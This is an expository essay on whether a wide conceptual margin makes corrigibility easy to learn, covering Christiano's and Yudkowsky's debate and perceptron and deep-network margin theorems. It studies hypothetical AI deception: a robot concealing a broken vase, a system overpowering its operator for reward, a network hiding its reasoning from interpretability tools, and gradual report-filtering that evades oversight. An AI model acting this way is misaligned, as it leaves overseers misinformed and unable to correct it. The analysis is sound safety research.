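# The argument that a wide conceptual margin makes corrigibility easy to learn

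## Corrigibility, classifiers and margins

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it keeps people informed about itself and leaves them able to correct, redirect or stop it. Developers can try to train a neural network to behave this way by giving it examples of corrigible and incorrigible behavior and adjusting it until it responds to the difference. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their developers intend, expect this to be easy. They argue that the two kinds of behavior differ so plainly, with so few borderline cases, that a network could learn the distinction from a small number of examples, even if people had labeled some of them wrongly. The idea resembles a result from learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, in which a wide gap between two classes makes them easier to tell apart. Whether that result applies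 here depends on which gap is wide and in what space it is measured.

### The broad sense of corrigibility and the narrow one

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced corrigibility to the research literature in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

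Soares and colleagues used a narrower sense of corrigibility in their mathematical model, one that covers only shutdown. In this sense, a corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also considers only shutdown and sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of control as separate matters.

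The argument about margins depends on the broad sense of corrigibility, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put in its widest form. His essay *Corrigibility* (2017), which shares its title with the earlier paper, applies the word to AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behavior, make better decisions, remain in effective control of his resources, and ensure that his AI systems keep doing all of this. Suppose a household robot, alone in the house, knocks over a valuable vase. It can tell its owner, or it can hide the pieces and deny everything when asked. Nobody has tried to shut the robot down, so the narrow sense doesn't apply. In the broad sense, the denial is plainly incorrigible, because it leaves the owner with a false belief about what the robot did and no reason to correct it.

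Anthropic uses the word in a similarly broad way in the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It lists a cluster of "broadly safe" behaviors: staying within sanctioned limits, honesty toward the people and organizations responsible for the model, caution about drastic or irreversible actions, and not undermining legitimate oversight. It calls a model that is safe in this way corrigible. Corrigibility in this sense is not blind obedience. A model may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, provided that it does not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to resist correction. A robot that openly refuses to help its owner swindle a neighbor is still corrigible on this account, but one that agrees and then secretly botches the job is not. Anyone who labels examples of corrigible behavior therefore cannot judge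 them by whether the system did as it was told.

These lists are not exact definitions. In a comment under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano granted that a useful concept of corrigibility, if there is one, "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that researchers had no training regime they believed would ensure it. In his own essay he gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can articulate in advance and that plays an important role in analyzing AI systems. He does not think developers need a simple specification to build a corrigible system. He hopes agents will learn corrigibility from human supervision of their reasoning, along with the other useful features of reasoning, so his plan depends heavily on how easy corrigibility is to learn.

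### How training teaches a distinction

A classifier is a function that takes an example and returns one of a fixed set of answers, here "corrigible" or "incorrigible". To train one, people collect examples and label each with the answer they believe is right. They then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing down a rule for choosing the answer. In the vase case, an example might be a written account of what the robot did after the accident, and the label might be the verdict of a person who read it. Training has succeeded if the classifier also gives the right answer on accounts it was not trained on.

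The classifier receives each example as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. It divides this space into regions, each with one answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the example, *w* is a list of weights (one for each entry of *x*) and *b* is a constant. It answers "corrigible" when the result is positive and "incorrigible" when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where the result is zero.

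Now give each example a label *y*, which is +1 for corrigible and −1 for incorrigible. The distance of the example from the boundary, counted as positive if the classifier gets it right, is

*y* (*w* · *x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The geometric margin is the smallest of these values over all the examples. For a classifier that gets every example right, it is simply the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

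If the pair (5, 5) represents a corrigible example and (0, 0) an incorrigible one, a classifier with *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −10 gives them the sums 25 and −10. The length of *w* is 5, so the points lie 5 and 2 units from the boundary, and the geometric margin is 2. A boundary halfway between the points, at right angles to the line joining them, would also classify both examples correctly, but with a margin of about 3.5.

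So a geometric margin is defined only for a particular boundary, set of examples and way of measuring distance. Multiplying every coordinate in the example by ten raises the margin from 2 to 20, but the task is no easier, because the examples have spread out by the same factor. Stretching only one coordinate may change which example is nearest to the boundary. The same definition applies to a neural network, but its boundary is usually curved, so the short formula no longer works and one has to search for the closest point at which the network's output changes.

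### Concept, input and representation

People who say that corrigible and incorrigible behavior are "far apart" seldom have such a list of numbers in mind. They could be measuring any of three things, and the broken vase example looks different under each.

As a matter of concepts, the question is whether the robot kept its owner informed. A person who knows all the facts can usually answer yes or no without much hesitation. The conceptual margin is the distance, without coordinates or a unit, that people claim to find between corrigible and incorrigible behavior as they conceive of them, with few borderline cases in the middle.

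A network receives text, an image or the output of a software tool, not the fact that the owner was informed or deceived. Its input space is the set of everything it can receive. A color photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and one can measure the distance between two photographs as the distance between their lists. Two pictures of the same shards on the same floor, one taken at noon and one at dusk, may be far apart by this measure even though the robot's conduct is identical. For text, one could count the words that have to change to turn one message into another.

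**The representation.** Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The robot's message "I broke the blue vase while dusting" becomes a new list of activations at each layer, and the space of possible activations at a layer is that layer's representation space. Messages that mean nearly the same thing may be close together in this space even if they share few words. Training adjusts the network's weights, which changes the message's activations but not the message itself. Training may therefore create a margin in the representation that the input lacked, but conceptual distance doesn't determine whether it will.

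The theorems about margins concern points with coordinates, so they can apply to the input or to the representation. They have no bearing on the concept until someone connects it to one of these.

### Recognizing corrigible behavior and being disposed to it

A network that correctly labels accounts of broken vases has learned to recognize corrigible behavior, but whether a robot tells its owner about the vase depends on how it is disposed to act when the accident happens. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, notes that today's models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they plausibly form human-like representations of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early on. He adds that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them.

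Even the examples differ between the two tasks. The recognizer receives a description of the accident and the robot's conduct, and judges the conduct. The robot receives only the accident and has to produce the conduct. A wide gap between accounts of honest and dishonest robots is therefore present only in the recognizer's input, since both kinds of robot face the same accident.

Christiano's essay offers one way to connect recognition to action. An approval-directed agent chooses what to do by predicting how happy its overseer would be with each possible action. Christiano argues that if the agent is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate the overseer or thwart a correction, it should not be hard to predict that the overseer will object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had suggested that this notion of what is easy is very anthropocentric. Christiano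 disagreed, writing that judging from a plan's description whether it misleads someone is objectively easy compared with devising the deceptive plan. The comparison gives some reason to think that an agent clever enough to deceive is also clever enough to recognize deception. But it does not establish how many examples the agent would need to learn from, and it helps only in a system where the prediction decides the action.

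The outcome may be quite different if developers attach a recognizer to a system whose goal conflicts with it. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that has a goal its programmers did not intend. The programmers add a penalty for deception, but the agent still gains if they believe its goal is the right one. It therefore has a reason to look for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. In classifier terms, it searches for deceptive actions on the permitted side of the decision boundary. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. This reasoning assumes an agent that already has an incentive to resist correction. Christiano thinks agents that act on their overseer's short-term preferences generally lack this incentive, because those preferences include how the agent should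 respond to being modified.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from a wide margin can be reconstructed as four premises. Christiano's essay supports the general idea that corrigible behavior is easy to learn, but he makes no claim there about distances between inputs or activations.

1. **Corrigible and incorrigible behavior are far apart in concept.** Few behaviors lie between them, and people who know the facts agree on most cases. The grounds for this, including graded versions of the vase and shutdown examples, are in "Why corrigible and incorrigible behavior might form two separate groups".
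2. **That distance appears in a space the learner uses.** "Why a difference in concept can vanish in the network's input" deals with the input space, and "Whether the network's internal representation keeps the two groups apart" with the representation space.
3. **A margin in that space cuts the number of examples needed and absorbs label errors.** The relevant theorems and their conditions are in "How a margin reduces the number of examples needed" and "How much label error a margin can absorb".
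4. **The learned boundary governs what the system does.** This requires a boundary in the right place, the subject of "Where training places the boundary between the two groups", and conduct that follows it. For the conduct, see "What tests on language models show, and whether the separation holds in new situations", which also covers Christiano's separate claim that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction.

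Mathematics can settle only the third premise, and only for examples that meet the theorems' conditions. The second and fourth are largely questions about particular networks and how people train them. If the second fails, the theorems will not apply, even if the conceptual distance is real. A network might still learn corrigible behavior quickly for another reason, such as having already learned most of the concept from human writing before anyone labeled an example.

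Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most clearly about the fourth premise. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky would not rely on a solution to corrigibility that people cannot formalize and check, even if a system appears to learn it from a few examples. The system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle the system considers explicitly and could reinterpret. But he limits most of his case for easy prediction to situations like those in training, and he grants that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to robustness failures and does not by itself protect against them.

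## Why corrigible and incorrigible behavior might form two separate groups

In a 2022 comment, Christiano explained why he expected a gap between corrigible and incorrigible behavior. Yudkowsky had challenged readers, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, to write down principles for building an AI system that carries out one limited task without destroying the world. His own examples included "low impact", "shutdownability" and "myopia". Christiano doubted that a long list of such principles would help anyone build a corrigible system or think about one. He preferred to ask what leads a system to be corrigible, and he gave a reason to think that corrigibility is "crisp", meaning roughly that the distinction survives small changes in where people draw the line.

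Christiano thinks corrigibility is more likely to be crisp among systems that their overseer thinks perform well. If we include behavior that the overseer dislikes, there may be no gap between corrigible and incorrigible behavior.

### The broken vase in four grades

The broken vase example comes from this comment. Christiano lists four things a cleaner who broke the vase could do. The cleaner could tell the owner. It could clear up the pieces without mentioning them. It could make a weak effort to hide the accident by taking out the trash, putting another object where the vase stood and denying all knowledge if asked. Or it could buy a similar-looking vase, put it in the same place and tell elaborate lies to conceal what happened.

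The owner prefers confession to silence, and silence to the weak cover-up. She would like the elaborate cover-up least of all if she understood it. But she doesn't notice anything wrong, so she gives it the best score. The ratings below follow Christiano's order, but the numbers (out of 10) are only illustrative.

| What the robot does | Rating if the owner knew everything | Rating the owner gives |
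|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner about the vase | 8 | 8 |
| Clears up and says nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Hides the evidence badly and denies it | 2 | 2 |
| Replaces the vase and lies consistently | 0 | 10 |

If we discard every behavior the owner rates below 7, confession and the elaborate cover-up remain, with nothing between them. These are Christiano's two disconnected pieces, a corrigible one around confession and an incorrigible one around successful concealment.

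Whether the behaviors form two groups depends on the cut-off. If we keep everything rated 5 or more, confession and silence both remain, and removing the weak cover-up still leaves a gap between them and the elaborate one. If we keep everything rated 2 or more, all four behaviors remain and there is no gap. Requiring good performance therefore creates the gap, but requiring the very best, with a cut-off of 9, would exclude the honest robot and leave only the elaborate cover-up.

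Christiano's second example is a request to shut down. The system could promptly turn off itself and any other systems it has running, or it could turn itself off and leave the others running. It could also stay on and try, without success, to stop the operator from giving it a low reward, or stay on and overpower the operator, who then cannot give it a low reward. Christiano says the last option may score even better than prompt shutdown, depending on how one defines good performance in the operator's eyes. The incorrigible group of high-scoring behaviors exists if developers count whatever number ends up in the system's reward record, but not if they count only the ratings an operator freely gives, because an operator who has lost control gives none.

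The same pattern can appear in a system's reasoning. In Christiano's third example, people use interpretability tools to look inside a network and learn what it is thinking and why. A network that ignores the tools is best. One that notices them and tries to think in ways that look good is worse, and one that tries to hide this and fails is worse still. But a network that hides all evidence of its deception gets an excellent rating.

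### Why the middle gets low ratings

In each example, the person at first understands what is going on and can give feedback based on that understanding. The system can reduce her understanding or her ability to respond. A small reduction fails, and she gives the system a lower rating for trying. The system gets its highest rating when the reduction is large enough that she no longer knows what happened or can no longer object.

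Christiano therefore defines the desired behavior in two parts. The first is a vague sense of what it means to be informed and in control, which he admits is unlikely to be crisp. The second is what happens when people lose a little information or control, since they then try to regain it. An owner who finds an unfamiliar ornament in place of her vase will ask about it, and the robot must then either confess or lie more thoroughly. Few behaviors that score well remain borderline cases of "informed", so nobody has to define the word exactly. Christiano suggests that an ordinary human sense of being in control may be enough to make systems far more capable than people usefully corrigible.

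He had described a similar process in 2018. Suppose an AI system is trying to change his beliefs without his knowledge. He asks what it wants from the conversation. If it tells him, he objects and it stops. If it lies, he asks related questions, and its answers start to conflict unless it invents more lies to support the first. Enough questions should reveal whether the system is behaving corrigibly or working hard to undermine his understanding. He hoped to base a definition of corrigibility on this test.

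But the ratings in the middle are low only if people catch failed concealment often enough. Suppose a weak cover-up gets a 2 when the owner discovers it and a 10 when she doesn't. If she discovers nine in ten, the average rating is 2.8, far below the 8 for confession. If she discovers one in ten, the average is 9.2, which is higher than confession. The averages are equal when she discovers one in four, so the gap can close even though the robot's options stay the same. The separation therefore depends on the owner's attention and tools as well as on the robot, and it is likely to be weakest where people cannot follow the system's work.

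Christiano uses a footnote to address the case of an owner who doesn't want to hear about every breakage. He grants that people may want to save their attention, and that what is worth mentioning depends on their values in complicated ways, but he says this doesn't affect which group of behaviors is corrigible. That seems right for a robot that keeps quiet about the vase but tells the truth when asked. It is less obvious if the owner has told the robot to manage the house and replace whatever breaks. A robot that buys an identical vase and never mentions it may be following her instructions or hiding its clumsiness. It acts the same way in both cases until someone asks about the vase, and nobody in this household has a reason to ask.

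### From two groups to a quick classifier

Christiano added in a later reply that if the well-rated behaviors fall into two disconnected groups, many functions separate them, so a learner can find such a function relatively quickly. Almost all of the learner's work is building a good model of the world and predicting which actions a person would rate highly.

In the vase example, the learner first needs to predict that the owner will find the shards in the trash, or that she won't notice the new vase. It uses this to predict her ratings and sets aside the behaviors she would dislike. It then needs a rule that separates the remaining behaviors into corrigible and incorrigible ones. The rule could check whether the owner ends up with a false belief, whether the robot answers a direct question falsely, or whether it spends money to cover up the accident. These rules may disagree about a robot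 that clears up in silence, but a rating cut-off of 7 already excludes that case. All three classify confession and the elaborate cover-up correctly, so a few labels should be enough to find a rule that works.

The existence of many separators doesn't by itself make learning quick. Any finite set of distinct points has infinitely many separators, even if the two classes are thoroughly mixed, because a function can always bend around each point. For learning to be quick, a large share of the functions the learner is likely to choose must separate the groups. A geometric margin is one way to guarantee this, but Christiano doesn't specify a margin or a number of examples. Separators that agree on one set of examples may also disagree on the next. For example, a rule about spending money works for the vase but is useless for a system that overpowers its operator.

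The argument also assumes a learner that already understands a lot. A network that cannot predict whether the owner will notice the new vase cannot tell which behaviors to set aside, so all four grades of the example remain possible for it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah includes this condition in his shorter version of the claim. In an exchange with Simon Skade, Shah said that he imagines an AI system that acquires, through gradient descent (the standard procedure for training a network), a motivation to be corrigible toward its operator. He thinks this is feasible because corrigibility is "a relatively clear boundary (for an intelligent system)" and so should be relatively easy to learn.

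Shah's version goes further than Christiano's corollary about classifiers because it concerns a motivation, not just the ability to sort examples. Shah stated it in one sentence and gave no separate argument that the boundary is clear.

Shah also made an argument about systems that try to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what those preferences are. Such systems accept many kinds of correction because the person knows something they don't. Skade objected that they stop being correctable once their general capability matches that of the smartest people. Shah disagreed, but said his main reason was instead the clear boundary between corrigible and incorrigible behavior. That boundary does not disappear when the system learns what people want. The fourth premise concerns whether the system will act on it, and Skade expected problems with that premise. As he read Yudkowsky, training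 for corrigible behavior would produce only habits that a powerful system treats as constraints to get around.

### One dimension or many

Other commenters on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* were not sure what Christiano meant by crispness. One pictured a small pool of low ratings between doing a task honestly and breaking a person's ability to rate it. This commenter didn't know whether the pool always exists, or how anyone could use it to keep a powerful system on the honest side.

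Christiano replied that he calls a distinction crisp if the space has two disconnected components, and that this kind of non-convexity seemed fundamental to him. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Well-rated behavior is not convex in the vase example, because halfway between confession and a thorough cover-up lies a weak cover-up, which the owner rates badly. But a non-convex set can still be connected. A horseshoe is in one piece, even though a straight line between its tips leaves the metal. Similarly, the bad rating for a weak cover-up does not rule out another path from confession to a thorough cover-up along which all the behavior is rated well.

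Another commenter wrote that the components felt disconnected in one dimension but might not be in three dimensions or in many. The commenter suggested that, if they do join, it might be once the system can argue about philosophy in a certain way, once it is uncertain about its operator's preferences, or once it can switch off or distract parts of its own mind without the other parts noticing.

The number of dimensions matters because a barrier that divides a line may not divide a plane. Removing a single point cuts a line in two, but a pond leaves a field in one piece because people can walk around it. Only a ditch from edge to edge divides the field. In a space of *n* dimensions, the barrier needs *n* − 1 dimensions and no holes. Christiano's grades vary mainly in how much effort the system puts into hiding something or escaping control, and they show a barrier along that dimension. A real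 plan also varies in its timing, its wording, whom it involves and what those people already believe, and the examples don't show whether the barrier extends across all of these.

It is easy to imagine a path around the barrier. Suppose the robot tells its owner about the vase as soon as she comes home. In a slightly different version, it mentions the vase in an evening report. In another, the report covers everything that happened in the house, and the vase appears deep inside a long report. The owner then asks for a summary, and the robot leaves the vase out as a minor matter. Finally, the robot learns which topics she skips and files whatever she would object to under those headings. She may be content with every version, and she never catches the robot in a lie because it never tells one, but by the end of the series she is no longer informed.

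*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), which criticizes the idea that developers can refine corrigibility by testing and repair, gives a human example of the same type. Someone who pictures a mentor in enough detail to know the mentor's biases and blind spots can avoid everything the mentor would notice and, without needing a web of lies, still pursue things the mentor would reject on reflection.

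A commenter in the 2018 discussion described a similar case, in which an AI system has a biased understanding of moral philosophy but openly offers to discuss a moral question and answers everything honestly. Its user ends up convinced of something false, and no amount of questioning reveals a problem. Christiano accepted that this can happen. He wants a system that tries to help people in the way they want, and he does not expect it to rule out moral error. By that standard the biased but honest system may well count as corrigible, while the robot that files its accidents where the owner won't look does not. Both systems leave a person with a false belief without lying, but they differ in what they are trying to do, which an observer may be unable to tell from their behavior.

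### What Christiano gave up and what he kept

In answer to the question about dimensions, Christiano conceded that he doesn't think anyone can write down a topology over behaviors or policies in which the two groups are disconnected. If someone could, he remarked, "we'd probably be done". A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, and a topology specifies which parts of a space are connected, without giving distances. Anyone could trivially write down such a topology by declaring the two groups to be separate pieces, but that requires knowing beforehand which behaviors belong to which group. A topology would be useful if it were defined on other grounds and turned out to separate the groups.

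He wrote that if people had a distance metric with a buffer between corrigible and incorrigible behavior, they could use it to define the two. He also mentioned the hope that training will settle on corrigible behavior and that the low-rated middle will then make it hard to move to the other group. He does not think either idea works robustly, so he left his account as a vaguer intuition.

Christiano links the intuition to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a sensor. One approach to that problem tries to detect dishonest reporters by the work they must do to keep elaborate lies consistent. He does not believe this approach works either, though he thinks it captures something important. He guesses that researchers usually do better to study eliciting latent knowledge than corrigibility,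 because the core difficulties are probably similar and the goal is clearer.

Christiano still claims that corrigible and incorrigible behavior differ in kind, because people rate them highly for structurally different reasons. Confession does well because the owner understands what happened and approves of how the robot handled it, while the elaborate cover-up does well because she has no idea what happened. Christiano thinks this distinction is closer to a fact about how the world works than to an arbitrary line. He adds that critics should attack the distinction itself, and that it is no use pointing out how many ways there are to manipulate people. He has a point, since people can understand what cheating at chess is without a complete list of the ways to do it. But the number of ways does matter to the claim that the two kinds of behavior form disconnected pieces, because a single continuous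 path between them is enough to refute it.

### Tunnels between the groups

In a further reply in the thread, a commenter restated the discussion in terms of basins, regions of possible behavior that a system tends to stay in. The commenter described the principles Yudkowsky wanted as ways for designers to make the corrigible basin harder to leave, make the incorrigible basin harder to reach or less lethal, or prevent "tunnels", which are narrow routes between the basins with only a low barrier in the way. The commenter thought that the worst case is hard to solve mainly because of tunnels, and that without them there would be many ways to keep a system from leaving the corrigible basin in most directions.

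A barrier in most directions helps if a system moves at random. Suppose an owner would catch 999 out of 1,000 variants of concealment. A robot that picks a variant at random almost always gets a bad rating, but one that searches for the highest rating will look for the variant she misses, and a more capable robot is more likely to find it. The series of ever longer reports is one such tunnel through the barrier.

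A geometric margin depends only on the nearest examples. If corrigible and incorrigible behavior meet even in one place, examples from near that place will have a margin close to zero, however far apart most examples are. Developers who collect no examples there will measure a wide margin that is accurate for their data but wrong for the behavior they care about.

One commenter doubted that developers could list all the situations in which ratings fall and then rise again, and described a loophole of the kind that Soares and colleagues expected an agent to look for. If a rule penalizes actions that the owner would dislike but doesn't notice, the system could decide that the rule doesn't apply when she doesn't notice that she doesn't notice. This is a serious objection to a written penalty, but it has less force against Christiano, who isn't proposing a rule and hopes the system will learn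 the distinction.

### Different in kind and far apart

Two things can differ in kind without being far apart. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery differ in kind because a central bank issued only one of them, and there are no borderline cases. But the forgery may look more like a new banknote than a crumpled genuine note does, because the forger tries to hide where it came from.

Christiano's distinction also concerns how a behavior came to get its high rating. The incorrigible group contains exactly those deceptions that work. To the owner, a living room with a replacement vase looks the same as one where nothing broke. If she labels examples by what she can see, she will mark the elaborate cover-up as good behavior.

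The case for a distance is stronger if we measure everything the robot did, not just what its owner saw. The elaborate cover-up involves a shopping trip, a payment and answers that have to stay consistent for months, while confession takes one sentence, so many actions would have to change to turn one into the other. The commenter who described tunnels also observed that elaborate deception may require complex changes to the environment, so a low-impact penalty on such changes can make it harder to reach, though not robustly. Christiano's difference in kind could therefore plausibly produce a difference in quantity, because a system usually has to do more to keep people misinformed than to tell them the truth.

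How much extra work deception takes depends on the system and its task. For the household robot, the extra work leaves a record, such as receipts. For an AI system that only writes reports, a false account may be as long as the true one and differ from it in a few words, and a capable system may need little effort to keep its story consistent. In either case, the learner benefits only if its examples include the record of what the system did and whoever labels them has read it.

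## How a margin reduces the number of examples needed

Suppose the learner receives the record of what the system did as a list of numbers, and every label is right. According to the third premise, a wide margin then reduces the number of examples the learner needs. The simplest theorem of this kind dates from the early 1960s and concerns the perceptron, a procedure for training a linear classifier.

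### The perceptron and its mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron keeps a list of weights *v*, which starts at zero, and takes the examples one at a time. For each example *x*, it computes *v* · *x* and answers with the sign of the result. If the answer differs from the label *y*, or the result is zero, this counts as a mistake and the perceptron adds *yx* to *v*. Otherwise, it leaves *v* unchanged. The procedure has no constant *b*, so its decision boundary passes through the origin, but adding a coordinate that equals 1 in every example restores the constant.

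Now suppose that no example is longer than *R*, and that some list of weights *u*, of length 1, separates the examples with a geometric margin of *g*. In other words, *y*(*u* · *x*) is at least *g* for every example. The learner doesn't know *u*. Block and Novikoff showed that the perceptron nevertheless makes at most (*R*/*g*)² mistakes, no matter how many examples it sees or in what order. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, repeat the short proof:

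1. Each mistake adds *yx* to *v*, which raises *v* · *u* by at least *g*. After *k* mistakes, *v* · *u* is at least *kg*.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of *v* by 2*y*(*v* · *x*) + ‖*x*‖². The first term is zero or negative because the answer was wrong, and the second is at most *R*². After *k* mistakes, the length of *v* is therefore at most √*k* *R*.
3. Since *u* has length 1, *v* · *u* cannot exceed the length of *v*. So *kg* ≤ √*k* *R*, which gives *k* ≤ (*R*/*g*)².

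With *R* = 1, a margin of 0.25 allows at most 16 mistakes and a margin of 0.01 allows at most 10,000. Halving the margin quadruples the limit.

The proof doesn't use the number of dimensions. To see why a margin can replace it, take 16 examples of length 1, all at right angles to one another. However we label them, some *u* separates them with a margin of exactly 0.25. Learning one example's label doesn't help with the others, so the perceptron gets each of the 16 wrong the first time. No other learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, because an opponent could choose each label after hearing the learner's answer. If a seventeenth example could also take either label at the same margin, the opponent could force a seventeenth mistake, which would exceed the limit. So with a margin of 0.25, a learner has to find out about at most 16 cases separately, even in a space of a million dimensions.

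### From mistakes to examples

Developers want to know how often a trained classifier will be wrong about a new case. Freund and Schapire answer this with a method from Helmbold and Warmuth. Given *n* labeled examples, pick a number *r* at random from 0 to *n*, run the perceptron on the first *r* examples, and use the resulting weights to judge the new case. If the examples and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, the new case is no different from any other example in a sequence of *n* + 1. The chance of an error is then at most the expected number of mistakes in such a sequence divided by its length, or

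(*R*/*g*)² / (*n* + 1)

The table shows roughly how many examples this takes when *R* = 1.

| Margin | Most mistakes | Examples for 1% error | Examples for one error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,600 | 16 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Instead of stopping at a random point, one can take a majority vote over all the stopping points. This may do much better, but it doubles the guaranteed upper bound on the error rate. Freund and Schapire also quote a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that avoids the doubling for a perceptron that goes through the examples repeatedly until it gets them all right.

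These figures are upper limits, and a perceptron that makes 4 mistakes where the limit is 16 needs only a quarter of the examples. Still, they give some idea of what "few examples" might mean. A small team could label 1,600 accounts of robots and vases, but not 16 million.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

Even a better algorithm would need millions of examples to reach the error rate in the last column. Suppose a household robot meets one everyday kind of situation and 15 rare kinds, with features at right angles to one another, as in the example above. Each rare kind turns up once in *n* situations on average. After *n* examples, there is about a 37% chance that a given rare kind has never appeared. The learner then has to guess its label, and will be wrong half the time. The expected error is about 15 × 0.37 × 0.5 / *n*, or 2.8/*n*. So given only a margin of 0.25, no learner can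 guarantee one error in a million from fewer than about 2.8 million examples. That is a sixth of the perceptron's figure, but still far too many to label by hand.

With a margin, a classifier needs fewer examples to reach good average accuracy, but its remaining errors can all fall on one kind of case. Suppose one accident in 200 ends in a successful cover-up. A classifier that misclassifies all of these and nothing else has an error rate of 0.5%, which is better than the 1% in the table. Developers could collect more cover-ups until these made up half of the examples. An overall error rate of 1% would then mean an error rate of at most 2% on the cover-ups. But developers would have to find the cover-ups first, and the guarantee would apply only to cover-ups like the ones they found.

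The limit on mistakes is stronger than the error rate in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a distribution. It holds even if an opponent picks the examples. If people corrected the classifier after every error, and every case it ever met had a margin of at least 0.25, it would make no more than 16 mistakes. This suits Christiano's hope that people who are still informed and in control will go on correcting a system. But the limit depends on somebody noticing each mistake. If the classifier approves a replacement vase and the owner suspects nothing, nobody corrects it and it can make the same mistake again. The theorem also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much damage each one does.

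### Distance in the features the learner uses

The limit depends only on the ratio of *R* to *g*, so coordinates that carry no information about the label can raise it by increasing *R*. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in the color photograph is either −1 or +1. The photograph then has a length of about 388. If one of these numbers determines the label and the others vary freely, the margin is 1 and the limit is 388², or about 150,000 mistakes, which is roughly the number of dimensions.

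The margin also depends on which features the learner has. Let the first coordinate be +1 if the vase broke and −1 if it didn't, and let the second be +1 if the robot reports a breakage and −1 if it doesn't. The robot is honest when the two agree. No linear classifier can separate the two honest cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the two dishonest ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The midpoint of each pair is the origin, which would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

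The product of the first two coordinates is +1 when the report matches the facts and −1 when it doesn't. With this product as a third coordinate, the margin is 1, each example has a length of √3, and the perceptron makes at most 3 mistakes. With the product alone, it makes at most one. The robot behaves the same way in all three versions, but the task is impossible for a linear classifier in the first and trivial in the last.

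Freund and Schapire discuss this way of making classes separable, and use kernel functions to compute with such products without writing them all out. They found that kernels greatly improved the perceptron's accuracy on images of handwritten digits. They add that the new coordinates must not make the examples too much longer, since this would raise *R* along with *g*.

### Margins in deep networks

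The perceptron theorem does not cover the training of a whole deep network, because the network builds its own features and they change as it trains. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a theorem that covers this case in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Their network has one output for each class, and its answer is the class with the largest output. They define the margin of an example as the output for the correct class minus the largest other output.

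This output margin measures confidence, but doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every output margin without changing any answer. Bartlett and colleagues therefore compare the margin with the network's spectral complexity. They compute this by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then applying a correction. The comparison also links the output margin to the geometric one, because if the whole network stretches differences by a factor of at most *L*, an output margin of *γ* guarantees a geometric margin of at least *γ*/(2*L*) in the input space.

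The theorem again assumes *n* independent examples from the distribution that new cases will come from. With high probability, the error rate on new cases is at most the fraction of training examples with an output margin below *γ*, plus a small allowance for chance and a term of about

*B* × (spectral complexity) / (*γ*√*n*)

where *B* is the typical length of an example and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The ratio in front of 1/√*n* plays the part of *R*/*g*, but the term shrinks much more slowly than the perceptron's error. If the ratio were 4, as it is for a perceptron with a margin of 0.25, the term would reach 1% at 160,000 examples and one in a million at 16 trillion.

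To test the normalized margin, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random ones, which have no pattern to learn. The output margins looked similar in the two cases, but after normalization they were clearly smaller for the random labels. The theorem applies only to networks that already have large margins, however, and they left it as an open problem to show that ordinary training produces them.

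Later comparisons gave these bounds less support. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different settings and tested how well each of about 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training set. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0 and a reversed one −1. On CIFAR-10, a bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues scored −0.54, so networks with a worse bound tended to have a smaller gap. The inverse of the output margin scored 0.12, slightly better than chance. Jiang and colleagues also note that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for deep networks, meaning that the error rate they guarantee is too high to rule anything out.

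A survey, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), found that margin bounds can distinguish harder data sets from easier ones and corrupted labels from clean ones. But several of them get worse as the training set grows, when a bound on the number of examples should improve. The survey adds that this may be a fault of the existing bounds and not of the margin approach itself.

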